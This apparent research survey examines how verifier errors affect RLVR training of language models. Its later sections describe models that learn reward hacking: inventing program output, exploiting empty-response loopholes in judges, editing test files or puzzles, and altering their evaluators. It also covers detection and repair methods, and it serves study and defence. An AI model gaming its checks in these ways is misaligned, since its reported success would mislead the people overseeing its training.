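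False negatives also slow learning late in training, when wrong rollouts are rare. Without false negatives, nearly every rollout passes and σ shrinks towards zero in proportion to √*p*. Dividing by σ then partly compensates for the shortage of wrong rollouts. The speed is proportional to *p*<sup>1.5</sup>, so *p* declines as 1/*t*², where *t* is training time. With false negatives, some correct rollouts keep failing, so σ levels off (at 0.3 if the false-negative rate is 10%). The speed becomes proportional to *p*², and *p* declines only as 1/*t*. Ten times as much training then cuts the error rate by a factor of ten instead of a hundred. False positives don't have this effect because there are hardly any wrong rollouts left to accept.

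A KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy (usually the starting model), can turn slower learning into a lasting gap in accuracy. Its pull grows as the policy moves away, and training settles where that pull balances the push from the rewards. Verifier errors weaken the push but not the pull, so training settles closer to the reference copy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the final accuracy is then strictly lower than with a perfect verifier, although still higher than at the start.

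The proof doesn't show that the loss is large. For a starting solve rate of 20% and a penalty weight of 1, their formula gives a final solve rate of 68% with a perfect verifier and 55% with 10% errors of each kind. With a weight of 0.1, both are above 99.99%. Many recent recipes, including the one Khatri and colleagues started from, leave out the penalty.

### Experiments with injected errors

To test the theory, researchers randomly flip some verdicts from a verifier they treat as perfect, train a policy on the altered verdicts, and evaluate it with the original verifier.

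Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. Training with clean rewards raised this to 20.8%, and training with a verifier with a *J* of 0.7 raised it to 18.6%. Accuracy rose only to 13.4% at a *J* of zero and fell to 0.16% at −0.1.

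These results support the predicted change of direction at zero. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because responses grew too long as the policy got worse. The training code gave truncated responses a reward of zero, which could have pushed *J* lower still. The runs ended too soon to test the other prediction, that noisy and clean training eventually reach the same accuracy.

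Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report that training can tolerate many wrong rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO and inverted the reward of every rollout for a random 40% of the questions, which corresponds to a *J* of 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Training collapsed only when they inverted the rewards for half of the questions.

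But most of that rise depended little on checking answers. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". The policy still peaked at 70.2%, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space. Correct verdicts therefore added at most about 5.6 points at the peak, and the inverted rewards removed 3.8 of those. The result also depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly.

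Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. Their main experiment also inverts whole groups. The average test score late in training was within one point of the clean baseline at every error rate up to 20%, and about two points below it at 30%. With only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting, the experiment can't rule out a moderate loss at 20%, where the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the best score fell from 90.0 to 81.7.

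Inverting all the rewards in a group is a mild form of noise. It reverses the sign of every advantage, so if it happens with probability *e*, the average update is (1 − 2*e*) times the clean one and points the same way whenever *e* is below one half. If all the rollouts in a group are correct, inversion turns every pass into a fail, but the rewards are still identical, so the group still contributes nothing to the update.

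Independent flips can give different rewards to rollouts that are all correct. If a verifier flips each verdict with a probability of 10%, about 81% of groups with 16 correct rollouts will contain at least one false rejection. A single rejected rollout among 16 gets an advantage of −3.87, so training strongly discourages a correct solution. This may explain why independent flips did more damage in Plesner and colleagues' comparison. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 89.1 when they inverted whole groups and 86.4 when they flipped rollouts separately. The second figure comes from only two runs, but a single run with another model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar difference. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, had inverted whole questions because they expected separate flips to have little effect on the final result.

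El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts separately and found much larger losses in some models. The table compares the experiments, using average test scores for MBPP and accuracies for the others.

| Experiment | Verdicts flipped together | J | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues: Qwen2.5-3B, Python | One rollout | 0.7 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues: Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | One rollout | 0.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 |
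| El Mansouri and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, MATH | One rollout | 0.7 | 52.2 | 39.5 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues: Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | One rollout | 0.7 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, MBPP | One rollout | 0.8 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Plesner and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, MBPP | Whole group | 0.4 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
| Lv and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | All rollouts for a question | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |

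*J* predicts the direction of learning well but the size of the loss poorly. At the same *J* of 0.7, one model lost 12.7 points on MATH and another lost 1.8. The largest policy in the table has 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear how these losses would change for much larger models.

### Trading training compute for verifier quality

If errors only slow learning, the theory gives a rough estimate of when faster checking makes up for the extra training steps. On problems of medium difficulty, a verifier with a *J* of 0.8 needs about 1.25 times as many steps as a perfect one. Even if this verifier took no time to run, replacing a perfect one with it would save time overall only if checking had taken more than a fifth of each step. The replacement would help in the Lean set-up of Milikic and colleagues, where checking takes 40% of the time, but not in *Dockerless*, where it takes 7%. On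 very hard problems, according to the formula, 10% errors of each kind make learning about four times slower. Even removing the check that took the largest share of the time in the earlier table, 67%, would not make up for that.

The direct evidence is less favourable. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (ICML 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems. It injected errors of both kinds and tried to compensate by sampling more rollouts per problem. Each increase in rollouts helped less than the one before, and the gap in accuracy persisted.

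This counts against the idea that any form of compute can replace a good verifier, and Rad and colleagues do list extra rollouts among the remedies. But their equation for the average speed doesn't include the group size. A larger group reduces the random scatter around the predicted path without changing the average update. More training steps would be a fairer test of the theory, if they continued until both the noisy and clean runs levelled off.

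### Which kind of error costs more

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether false positives or false negatives are worse. Rad and colleagues compared two verifiers with a *J* of 0.3. The policy reached 16.0% with 70% false negatives and no false positives, and 14.6% with the rates swapped. They conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. The ICML study found that accuracy fell faster with false negatives, and recommends reducing those first.

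Problem difficulty could account for the disagreement. Rad and colleagues' policy solved only 13% of its problems at the start. For a problem with that solve rate, the formula gives a gap of 1.56 with the false negatives and 0.68 with the false positives, which agrees with their result. GSM8K is much easier, even for small models, and on easy problems the formula says that false negatives cost more. To confirm this, someone would have to vary the difficulty and the type of error in the same experiment. (Rad and colleagues instead link their result to the late decline in errors, but that part of the theory favours the verifier without false negatives, which did worse.)

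In an earlier version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues concluded that precision matters more than recall, so developers should worry more about false positives. They withdrew this as a general claim in the current version because their experiment couldn't separate the effects of precision and recall. For each group, the code chose at random whether to turn every pass into a fail and, independently, whether to turn every fail into a pass. If only one happens, all the rewards in the group are the same and the group gives no signal. If both happen, the rewards are inverted. Swapping the two error rates leaves the probabilities of these outcomes unchanged, so any difference between the swapped settings comes from chance or side effects of the set-up.

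When El Mansouri and colleagues trained on GSM8K with two real reward models, the one with the lower *J* produced the better policies. AceMath-7B-RM has a very low false-positive rate and a high false-negative rate, which give it a *J* of 0.59. The other reward model had 21.6% false positives and 32.4% false negatives, for a *J* of 0.46. Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% with AceMath and 64.0% with the other model. This fits the view that false negatives do more harm on easy problems, but these runs used a variant of GRPO without the division by σ, so the formula can't explain the result. Alternatively, the estimates of *J*, which come from artificially corrupted answers, may be wrong.

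### Wrong answer keys

Unlike a random flip, an error in the answer key recurs every time the problem comes up. Suppose the key is wrong and 30% of the policy's wrong rollouts match it. The verifier accepts none of the correct rollouts and 30% of the wrong ones, so *J* is −0.3 on that problem. Training makes the policy worse there, even if *J* is positive over the whole dataset. If no rollout ever matches the key, the verifier rejects them all and the problem has no effect on training. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the same point, that a wrong label influences training only if the current policy can produce rollouts that match it.

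Claims that training tolerates wrong keys came largely from experiments that used a model's own wrong answers as the key. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) removed the problems whose keys were actually correct from one such dataset (the 16.4% mentioned earlier) and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769, all with wrong keys. The resulting policy scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a policy trained with correct keys, and 10.0 points lower on the harder AIME problems. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

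The training reward did not reveal the problem. It was on average 149% higher than with correct keys, because the wrong answers were ones this model already tended to give. When allowed several attempts per problem, the policy also solved fewer problems than the model before training, scoring up to 6.1 points lower. Fewer wrong keys did less harm, with a drop of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong.

Zhu and Kang also replaced the keys with random whole numbers. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, even though a policy will rarely match such a key. This may be because GRPO gives rare passes a large advantage. If a single rollout in a group of 16 matches the key by luck, it gets an advantage of +3.87, and training strongly reinforces whatever produced the guess.

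The same paper has some of the few results on large models. It corrected the 372 faulty examples in a set of 600 from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and the corrected version. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points higher with the corrected data. Wrong keys can therefore harm large models too, at least when more than half of a small training set is faulty.

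### Gains from random rewards

A reward that ignores the rollout has a *J* of zero, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement. However, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 for true rewards. Rewarding only the format of the answer raised it by 16.4 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.6, though Zhu and Kang later found correct answers in the dataset used for this last result. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models showed no such benefit, a difference that *Spurious Rewards* attributes to pretraining.

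One explanation is that training brings out abilities the model already has. A model that can solve a problem may still fail because its output rambles or puts the answer in the wrong place, and almost any reward that discourages these faults can help. The gains from format rewards and from Lv and colleagues' rewards for stock phrases fit this account, but it doesn't explain how a random reward could discourage these faults.

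Clipping may explain how random rewards can raise accuracy. It limits changes to a token's probability to about 20%. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches that limit at 0.12, but a token at 0.9 can't rise far enough to reach it, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but if the limit holds back only the unlikely tokens, the policy can drift towards what it already tends to write. That would raise accuracy if the model's usual approach is good.

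Others suspect that the gains come from memorisation. Given the first 40% of one MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word and solved it, while Llama-3.1-8B did not. If memorisation explains the gains, random rewards should fail on problems written after the model's training, whereas gains from better use of real ability should carry over to them.

Whatever the cause, the effect is not general. Rad and colleagues saw a gain of only 0.6 points at a *J* of zero, and Lv and colleagues saw a collapse. Plesner and colleagues' policy improved from 48.7 to a best score of 59.9 with half of its groups inverted, but the reward still penalised responses without a properly marked code block, so it wasn't entirely random. An improvement in a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that its verifier was good enough. Comparing the model with one from a run that rewards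 only the format is more informative.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, one can try to undo their effect. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), Cai, Wang and colleagues derive two corrections. The backward correction replaces each verifier reward *r* with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - b}{J}$$

where *b* is again the false-positive rate. With 10% errors of each kind, a pass becomes 1.125 and a fail becomes −0.125. A correct rollout then averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. These are the true rewards.

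The forward correction changes the weight of each rollout in the update and needs only the false-negative rate. For example, if the verifier rejects 10% of correct rollouts, the correction can give each accepted rollout a weight of +0.1 and each rejected rollout a weight of −0.9. Correct rollouts then have an average weight of zero and wrong rollouts an average of −*J*, so the update discourages wrong rollouts at any false-positive rate that keeps *J* positive. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improve training on mathematics and that the forward version is more stable when errors are frequent. They estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck rejected answers.

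The backward correction has no effect in standard GRPO because it subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another, and the normalisation removes both changes. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of what it would be without errors. In the GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the backward correction works without this replacement. With known error rates of 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, it raised Qwen3-0.6B from 62.2% to 68.3% on GSM8K, compared with 74.3% for clean rewards.

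This gain may not come from removing errors. In the variant without the division, subtracting the group mean cancels the constant *b* and leaves the ordinary advantage divided by *J*, so every advantage grows by the same factor. Apart from the overall step size, this is equivalent to weakening the KL penalty, which a developer could do without knowing any error rates. The effectively weaker penalty might also explain why Llama-3.2-1B scored higher with corrected noisy rewards (71.0%) than with perfect ones (65.7%).

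The gain from the full correction could also be due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran standard GRPO with only the backward correction, which they argue changes nothing. With one reward model, the score still fell from 76.5% to 72.8%, presumably because of random variation between runs. That drop is larger than the 2.7-point gain from the full correction in the same comparison.

Estimating the error rates takes labelled data. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training set, about 1,500 problems, which guaranteed *J* only to within about 20% of its value. A fixed estimate can also go out of date as the policy changes. When *J* is close to zero, the backward correction becomes unstable, because a *J* of 0.1 multiplies every reward and its random variation by ten.

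The corrections fail most clearly on wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half of the keys wrong and gave it the true error rates. Neither it nor four other modified algorithms consistently improved on plain GRPO, and all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean data. On the BIRD data, the forward correction left models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected examples, and one 120-billion-parameter model did significantly worse with the correction than without it. A single pair of error rates describes the whole dataset, but half of the problems have a sound key and the other half have a *J* of zero or below. Rescaling every reward in the same way can't reverse the update on problems with wrong keys without also reversing it on the others.

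## Errors the model can learn to trigger: stalled and collapsing training

A policy can learn to trigger a systematic false positive because it rewards the same behaviour every time, whereas random false positives rarely reward the same mistake twice. Suppose a verifier accepts any solution that contains a certain phrase. Whenever the policy uses the phrase, training makes it more likely to use it again, so the verifier errs more often and reinforces the phrase further. The rate of this kind of error can rise from below 1% to near 100% during training, while a random false-positive rate of 20% stays at 20%.

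The equation that Rad and colleagues derived for random errors gives an idea of the speed. Take a problem that the policy never solves, and a verifier that accepts every hack and rejects everything else. Hacks then take the place of correct rollouts in the equation, and their share *h* grows at a rate proportional to

$$\left[h(1-h)\right]^{1.5}$$

Hacks spread 27 times as fast at a share of 10% as they do at 1%, and 127 times as fast at 50%. Training can therefore look normal for hundreds of steps and then go wrong quickly.

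The problem is older than verifiable rewards. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising a policy against a learned reward model raises the true reward at first and lowers it later.

### An arithmetic task with planted errors

The most controlled evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse*, an ETH Zurich study. The task is to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate any number of these problems with their correct answers, so the researchers could plant an error in the verifier and still record the true reward of every rollout. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, using 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem.

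In some runs, the verifier's errors were random. In others, it rejected correct answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting, accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one, or accepted anything that contained a particular word. The table shows what percentage of the trained policy's attempts at new problems were correct.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
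| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with the common formatting | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

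The team classes the random errors and the formatting error as delays, because the policy learns more slowly but ends up near the clean result. This label fits the fourth row less well, since OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind there after 500 steps. The tolerance for near misses and the word "Certainly" produced a plateau, in which the true reward rises and then stalls well below the clean level. The word "python" produced a collapse, in which the true reward falls.

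Training plateaus because the verifier stops rejecting answers. The verifier that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Most groups then gave no training signal, and training no longer pushed the policy to get the sum exactly right.

The two words had different effects because the policy behaved differently when it used them. After opening with "Certainly", it mostly did the sum properly. With "python", it wrote a program and made up the output instead of running it. Every such rollout passed, so training reinforced invented answers until the policy stopped doing arithmetic.

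The pattern was the same with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the untrained Qwen model's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 53.3% when the team sampled its answers less randomly, so the plateaus at 64% and 69% may reflect more consistent output as much as better arithmetic.

### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

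To find out which triggers are dangerous, the team defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They sampled rollouts from the untrained model, computed each rollout's advantage *A*\* from its true reward, and averaged the advantages of the set *S*<sub>t</sub> of rollouts that contain the trigger *t*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

In a group of four with two correct rollouts, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both correct rollouts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage in that group is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = +0.33. A positive value means the trigger tends to accompany correct rollouts.

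The team then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted anything containing a certain three-word phrase. These four runs illustrate the results:

| Phrase | Share of rollouts before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
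| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only "Reason step by" made the policy collapse. "Let me verify" did no harm because it was rare and tended to accompany wrong answers, so it became rarer as the policy learned from its correct rollouts. "Reason step by" was common enough to spread before that could happen, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Both phrases with a positive conditional advantage, including the rare one, led to plateaus because the policy picked them up along with the correct method.

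Gupta and Joshi summarise this result by saying that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. The original paper treats the two as separate factors, and the examples don't fit a simple product. From top to bottom, the products are +0.033, +0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, while the final reward rises from 0.68 to 0.89 and then drops to 0.02. A clearly negative product is still a useful warning of collapse, but a developer can compute it only for a known trigger and needs true rewards for a sample of rollouts. The team used 10,240 rollouts and tested only phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them.

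A verifier's initial error rate leaves out both factors. At the start of training, the "python" verifier accepted far fewer wrong answers than one that accepts a random half of them, but it did far more damage. In another comparison, the team changed a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer so that it accepted them on only one side. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B. Errors above and below the right answer had roughly balanced out under the original verifier, but the one-sided tolerance seems to have pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

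A high initial error rate can also be fairly harmless. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-negative rate began near 100%. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo3-7B learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified, and both then improved at arithmetic. A policy can escape false negatives only if it can give correct answers in a form the verifier accepts, so a verifier that rejects every answer in one subject still prevents learning in that subject.

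The same verifier can affect models differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the loophole that had ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But the tolerance for near misses, which had caused only plateaus before, made this model collapse at most settings.

The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the verifier accepted "python" rollouts only 80% of the time, training slowed severely but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the error. One possible reason is that a trigger that works half the time is not worth using once honest attempts succeed more often.

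### When the hacked share grows

These experiments establish that an error can spread, but they give no general rule for when it will. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive one for a simplified model of training with exact, very small updates. They divide rollouts into correct ones (*G*), hacks (*H*) and rejected ones (*N*), and assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct rollout. The hacked share *q* is the proportion of accepted rollouts that are hacks. For each group, the vector *s̄* is the direction in which to change the policy's weights to make that group more probable. The hacked share grows if and only if

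$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The second term is the hack bias. The verifier gives hacks the same reward as correct rollouts, so hacks influence each update in proportion to their share. This term is never negative and increases with *q*.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, measures whether learning to write correct programs also makes hacks more likely. Suppose rejected programs are long and muddled, correct ones are shorter, and hacks are the shortest. A policy that learns to write shorter programs will then drift towards hacks, so the leakage is positive. If correct programs handle more special cases than rejected ones, and hacks handle the fewest, learning to handle special cases makes hacks less likely and the leakage is negative.

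When leakage is negative, the hacked share shrinks if it is below a threshold and grows if it is above. For example, the threshold is 20% if the first term equals −0.2 times the squared distance in the second term. The threshold moves during training because the directions change with the policy.

Accuracy can rise for a while even as hacks make up a growing share of the rollouts the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of rollouts and 10% of those are hacks, so 36% of all rollouts are correct. If acceptance rises to 80% and the hacked share to 30%, 56% are correct. If acceptance then reaches 95% and the hacked share 60%, only 38% are correct. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, accuracy rose and then fell when the hacked share started at 30%. It fell throughout when the share started at 50% and rose throughout when it started at 10%.

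They also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. This confirms that hacks can come to make up most of a policy's answers, but it doesn't show how a policy discovers them, because 30% of the examples in an earlier round of fine-tuning were hacks.

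A developer can't determine either term from the training log, because both depend on which accepted rollouts are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't even tell from the log alone whether hacks exist.

### Loopholes that nobody planted

Policies also learn to exploit flaws in ordinary verifiers. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on 500 problems from MATH, with a 30-billion-parameter model judge as the only source of reward. In five of ten runs, each with a different random seed, the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers, which the paper counts as a collapse. On the easier GSM8K problems, three of ten runs collapsed. Across both datasets, 88% of the judge's false positives were empty responses.

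The threshold for a collapse, 200 false positives, is only 2.5% of the 8,000 rollouts in a run. The average on MATH was 655 false positives and the median was 168, according to Gupta and Joshi, because some runs went far past the threshold. Since the runs differed only in their random seed, a developer who trained once could easily have concluded that the judge was safe.

Changing the policy or the judge changed the result. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold. With a different judge, all five runs collapsed for another reason: when a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge supplied its own and accepted the solution. Gupta and Joshi describe a more uniform outcome in another study, where 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock opening phrase.

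Damage of this kind can also be consistent across runs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against flawed verifiers on a task with an exact verifier, which scored every rollout during training. In every replication with one of the flawed verifiers, the policy earned less true reward than a policy trained on the exact reward, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

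Verifiers that don't use a model also have loopholes. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a logic task in which the model sees descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and has to find the rule behind the labels, such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier checks only whether the answer gives the right labels for the trains shown, so an answer that just lists the eastbound trains also passes.

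The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps. They used this verifier to reward one copy and a stricter one to reward the other. The stricter verifier renames the trains before testing the answer, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. In the first run, the original and stricter scores rose together until about step 250. Then the original score kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

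Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 such tasks to released models. GPT-5 nano used the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest, GPT-5 on one, and older models such as GPT-4o on none. They conclude that only models trained with verifiable rewards behave this way, but two OLMo 3 models trained that way never used the shortcut, and neither did GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort. They also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. A comparison between two open models is more informative. OLMo 3 32B used no shortcuts, while OLMo 3.1 32B, which had the same set-up but more reinforcement learning, used 13.

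### How earlier training prepares a model to hack

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle as a programming task. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns both a solution file and the test file that checks it, so it can pass by changing the test or the puzzle. The researchers kept the original puzzle, which let them measure exactly how often models did this.

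With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 example solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every one that passed the test. About 1.2% of the examples were hacks, which o4-mini had produced unprompted when it couldn't find a solution. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But during later reinforcement learning, two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached hacking rates of 80–90%, and their true reward fell.

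The examples affected how the model hacked as well as how often. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always changed the test, while a smaller model that had learned to hack without examples always changed the puzzle to fit an answer it could reach.

Llama-3.1-8B barely hacked even after fine-tuning, and three smaller models were also fairly resistant. This resistance may depend on how many hacks the fine-tuning data contains. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 examples and varied the share of hacks. Llama-3.2-3B, which had stayed below 20% in the first experiment, reached a hacking rate of about 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, though it got there sooner when the share was higher. They did not test Llama-3.1-8B with these amounts of hacks.

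The hacking carried over to other programming tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of passing HumanEval solutions that a monitoring model judged to be hacks rose from 3% to 38%. These solutions worked only for the visible test cases, a different kind of hack from the one in training. The monitor's judgments matched those of human reviewers reasonably well but not perfectly, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

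Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates hacking or only brings out what is already there. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds support for a more complicated answer, in which training on one problem can suppress or amplify hacking on others because the policy uses the same weights for all of them.

### What decides whether a policy finds a loophole

A policy can't learn a hack that it never tries. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) searched 174,760 responses from an untrained policy for 14 families of hacks that might fool a model judge, and found 19 cases, or about one in 9,200. A run of 128,000 rollouts, as in the arithmetic experiments, would contain about 14 cases if the policy didn't change. To study what happens next, the researchers had to add the hacks to an earlier round of fine-tuning. A policy's exposure to the different loopholes predicted which one it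 would exploit first.

Hacks are also reinforced more strongly when honest rewards are scarce, because a hack gets its largest advantage when nothing else in its group passes. Helff and colleagues found most shortcuts on the hardest tasks. In experiments by Gupta and Joshi, a policy could alter its evaluator. It stopped trying after early attempts failed, but later resumed and succeeded, most readily when honest rewards were scarce. One small model ended with a hacking rate of 99.9% and solved 1.2% of its problems.

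Policies do not always learn to exploit a verifier's errors. Gupta and Joshi report a study of MBPP, whose tests were known to accept some wrong programs. These errors inflated the training reward, but they did not become more common over 800 steps and did not reduce accuracy on held-out problems. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. They took longest to find the biases least connected to the task. A policy trained for 400 steps could therefore have missed a loophole that it would have found with slightly more training.

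### Searching a verifier for faults before training

Fuzzing is a standard way to test software by automatically feeding it large numbers of awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to verifiers for mathematics, tool calls and code. Ray wrote verifiers with typical bugs, such as accepting the first number in a response, and compared them with stricter versions. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The stricter ones accepted none.

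These percentages show which repairs help most, but they depend on the bugs and test cases that Ray chose, so they don't measure how faulty real verifiers are. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer lowered the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining false positives. For code, the verifier had to run hidden tests and stop accepting printed text in place of a returned value.

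Ray also tested a widely used mathematics library. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, and in all ten the right number appeared in the text but not as a proper final answer. A stricter check rejected all ten without rejecting any of the 40 correct answers, but it could interpret only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for the library. The stricter check could therefore reject correct answers if they were more varied.

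Ray used simple search procedures rather than training a language model. The procedures learned to exploit the buggy verifiers, but they chose from a fixed list of responses that already included the exploits. Fuzzing can show that a verifier accepts a wrong response, but not whether a policy will ever write that response. Sampling from the policy gives better evidence of that. In the MBPP study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 16 samples per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of these false rewards.

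### Retraining judges on known failures

Li and colleagues searched for short responses that their judge wrongly accepted, fine-tuned it to reject them, and repeated the reinforcement learning. None of the ten MATH runs or ten GSM8K runs collapsed. On MATH, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the policy's accuracy rose from 15.4% to 19.0%. Across both datasets, the retrained judge accepted 74 of the empty responses that policies had found during training, compared with 11,594 for the original judge.

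The repair was incomplete. In two of the ten MATH runs, the policy's responses still shrank to a few words, even though few wrong responses passed. Gupta and Joshi also ran a new search against retrained judges and found responses that the judges still wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The main comparison used one very small policy and one judge, so a stronger policy might find weaknesses that this one did not.

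### Checks that rule out a kind of hack

A structural check tests for a property that every real solution has but the hack doesn't. One example is renaming the trains in the logic task, which doesn't require a list of known hacks. In *Countdown-Code*, comparing the returned files with the originals would reveal every hack, because a wrong solution can pass only if the policy has changed the test or the puzzle. But each check works for only one kind of loophole, and someone has to understand the task well enough to think of it.

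Khalifa and colleagues compared several ways of using such information with Qwen2.5-7B, the model most prone to hacking. Reducing the reward for detected hacks brought the hacking rate below 20% and let the true reward keep improving. Larger penalties worked better. Telling the model not to tamper with the test also suppressed hacking but made the model much worse at the puzzle, and with the stricter wording its true reward fell to zero. Removing the hacked examples before fine-tuning worked best. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78. This method requires an exact check of every fine-tuning example, but only once.

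*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tried a less specific remedy on the same task. It added a second reward, learned from human demonstrations, for responses that resemble what people write. Accuracy came close to that of a policy trained on the true reward, with very little hacking, even though 10% of the demonstrations were hacks. The method depends on mostly honest demonstrations and, according to the paper, won't always prevent hacking.

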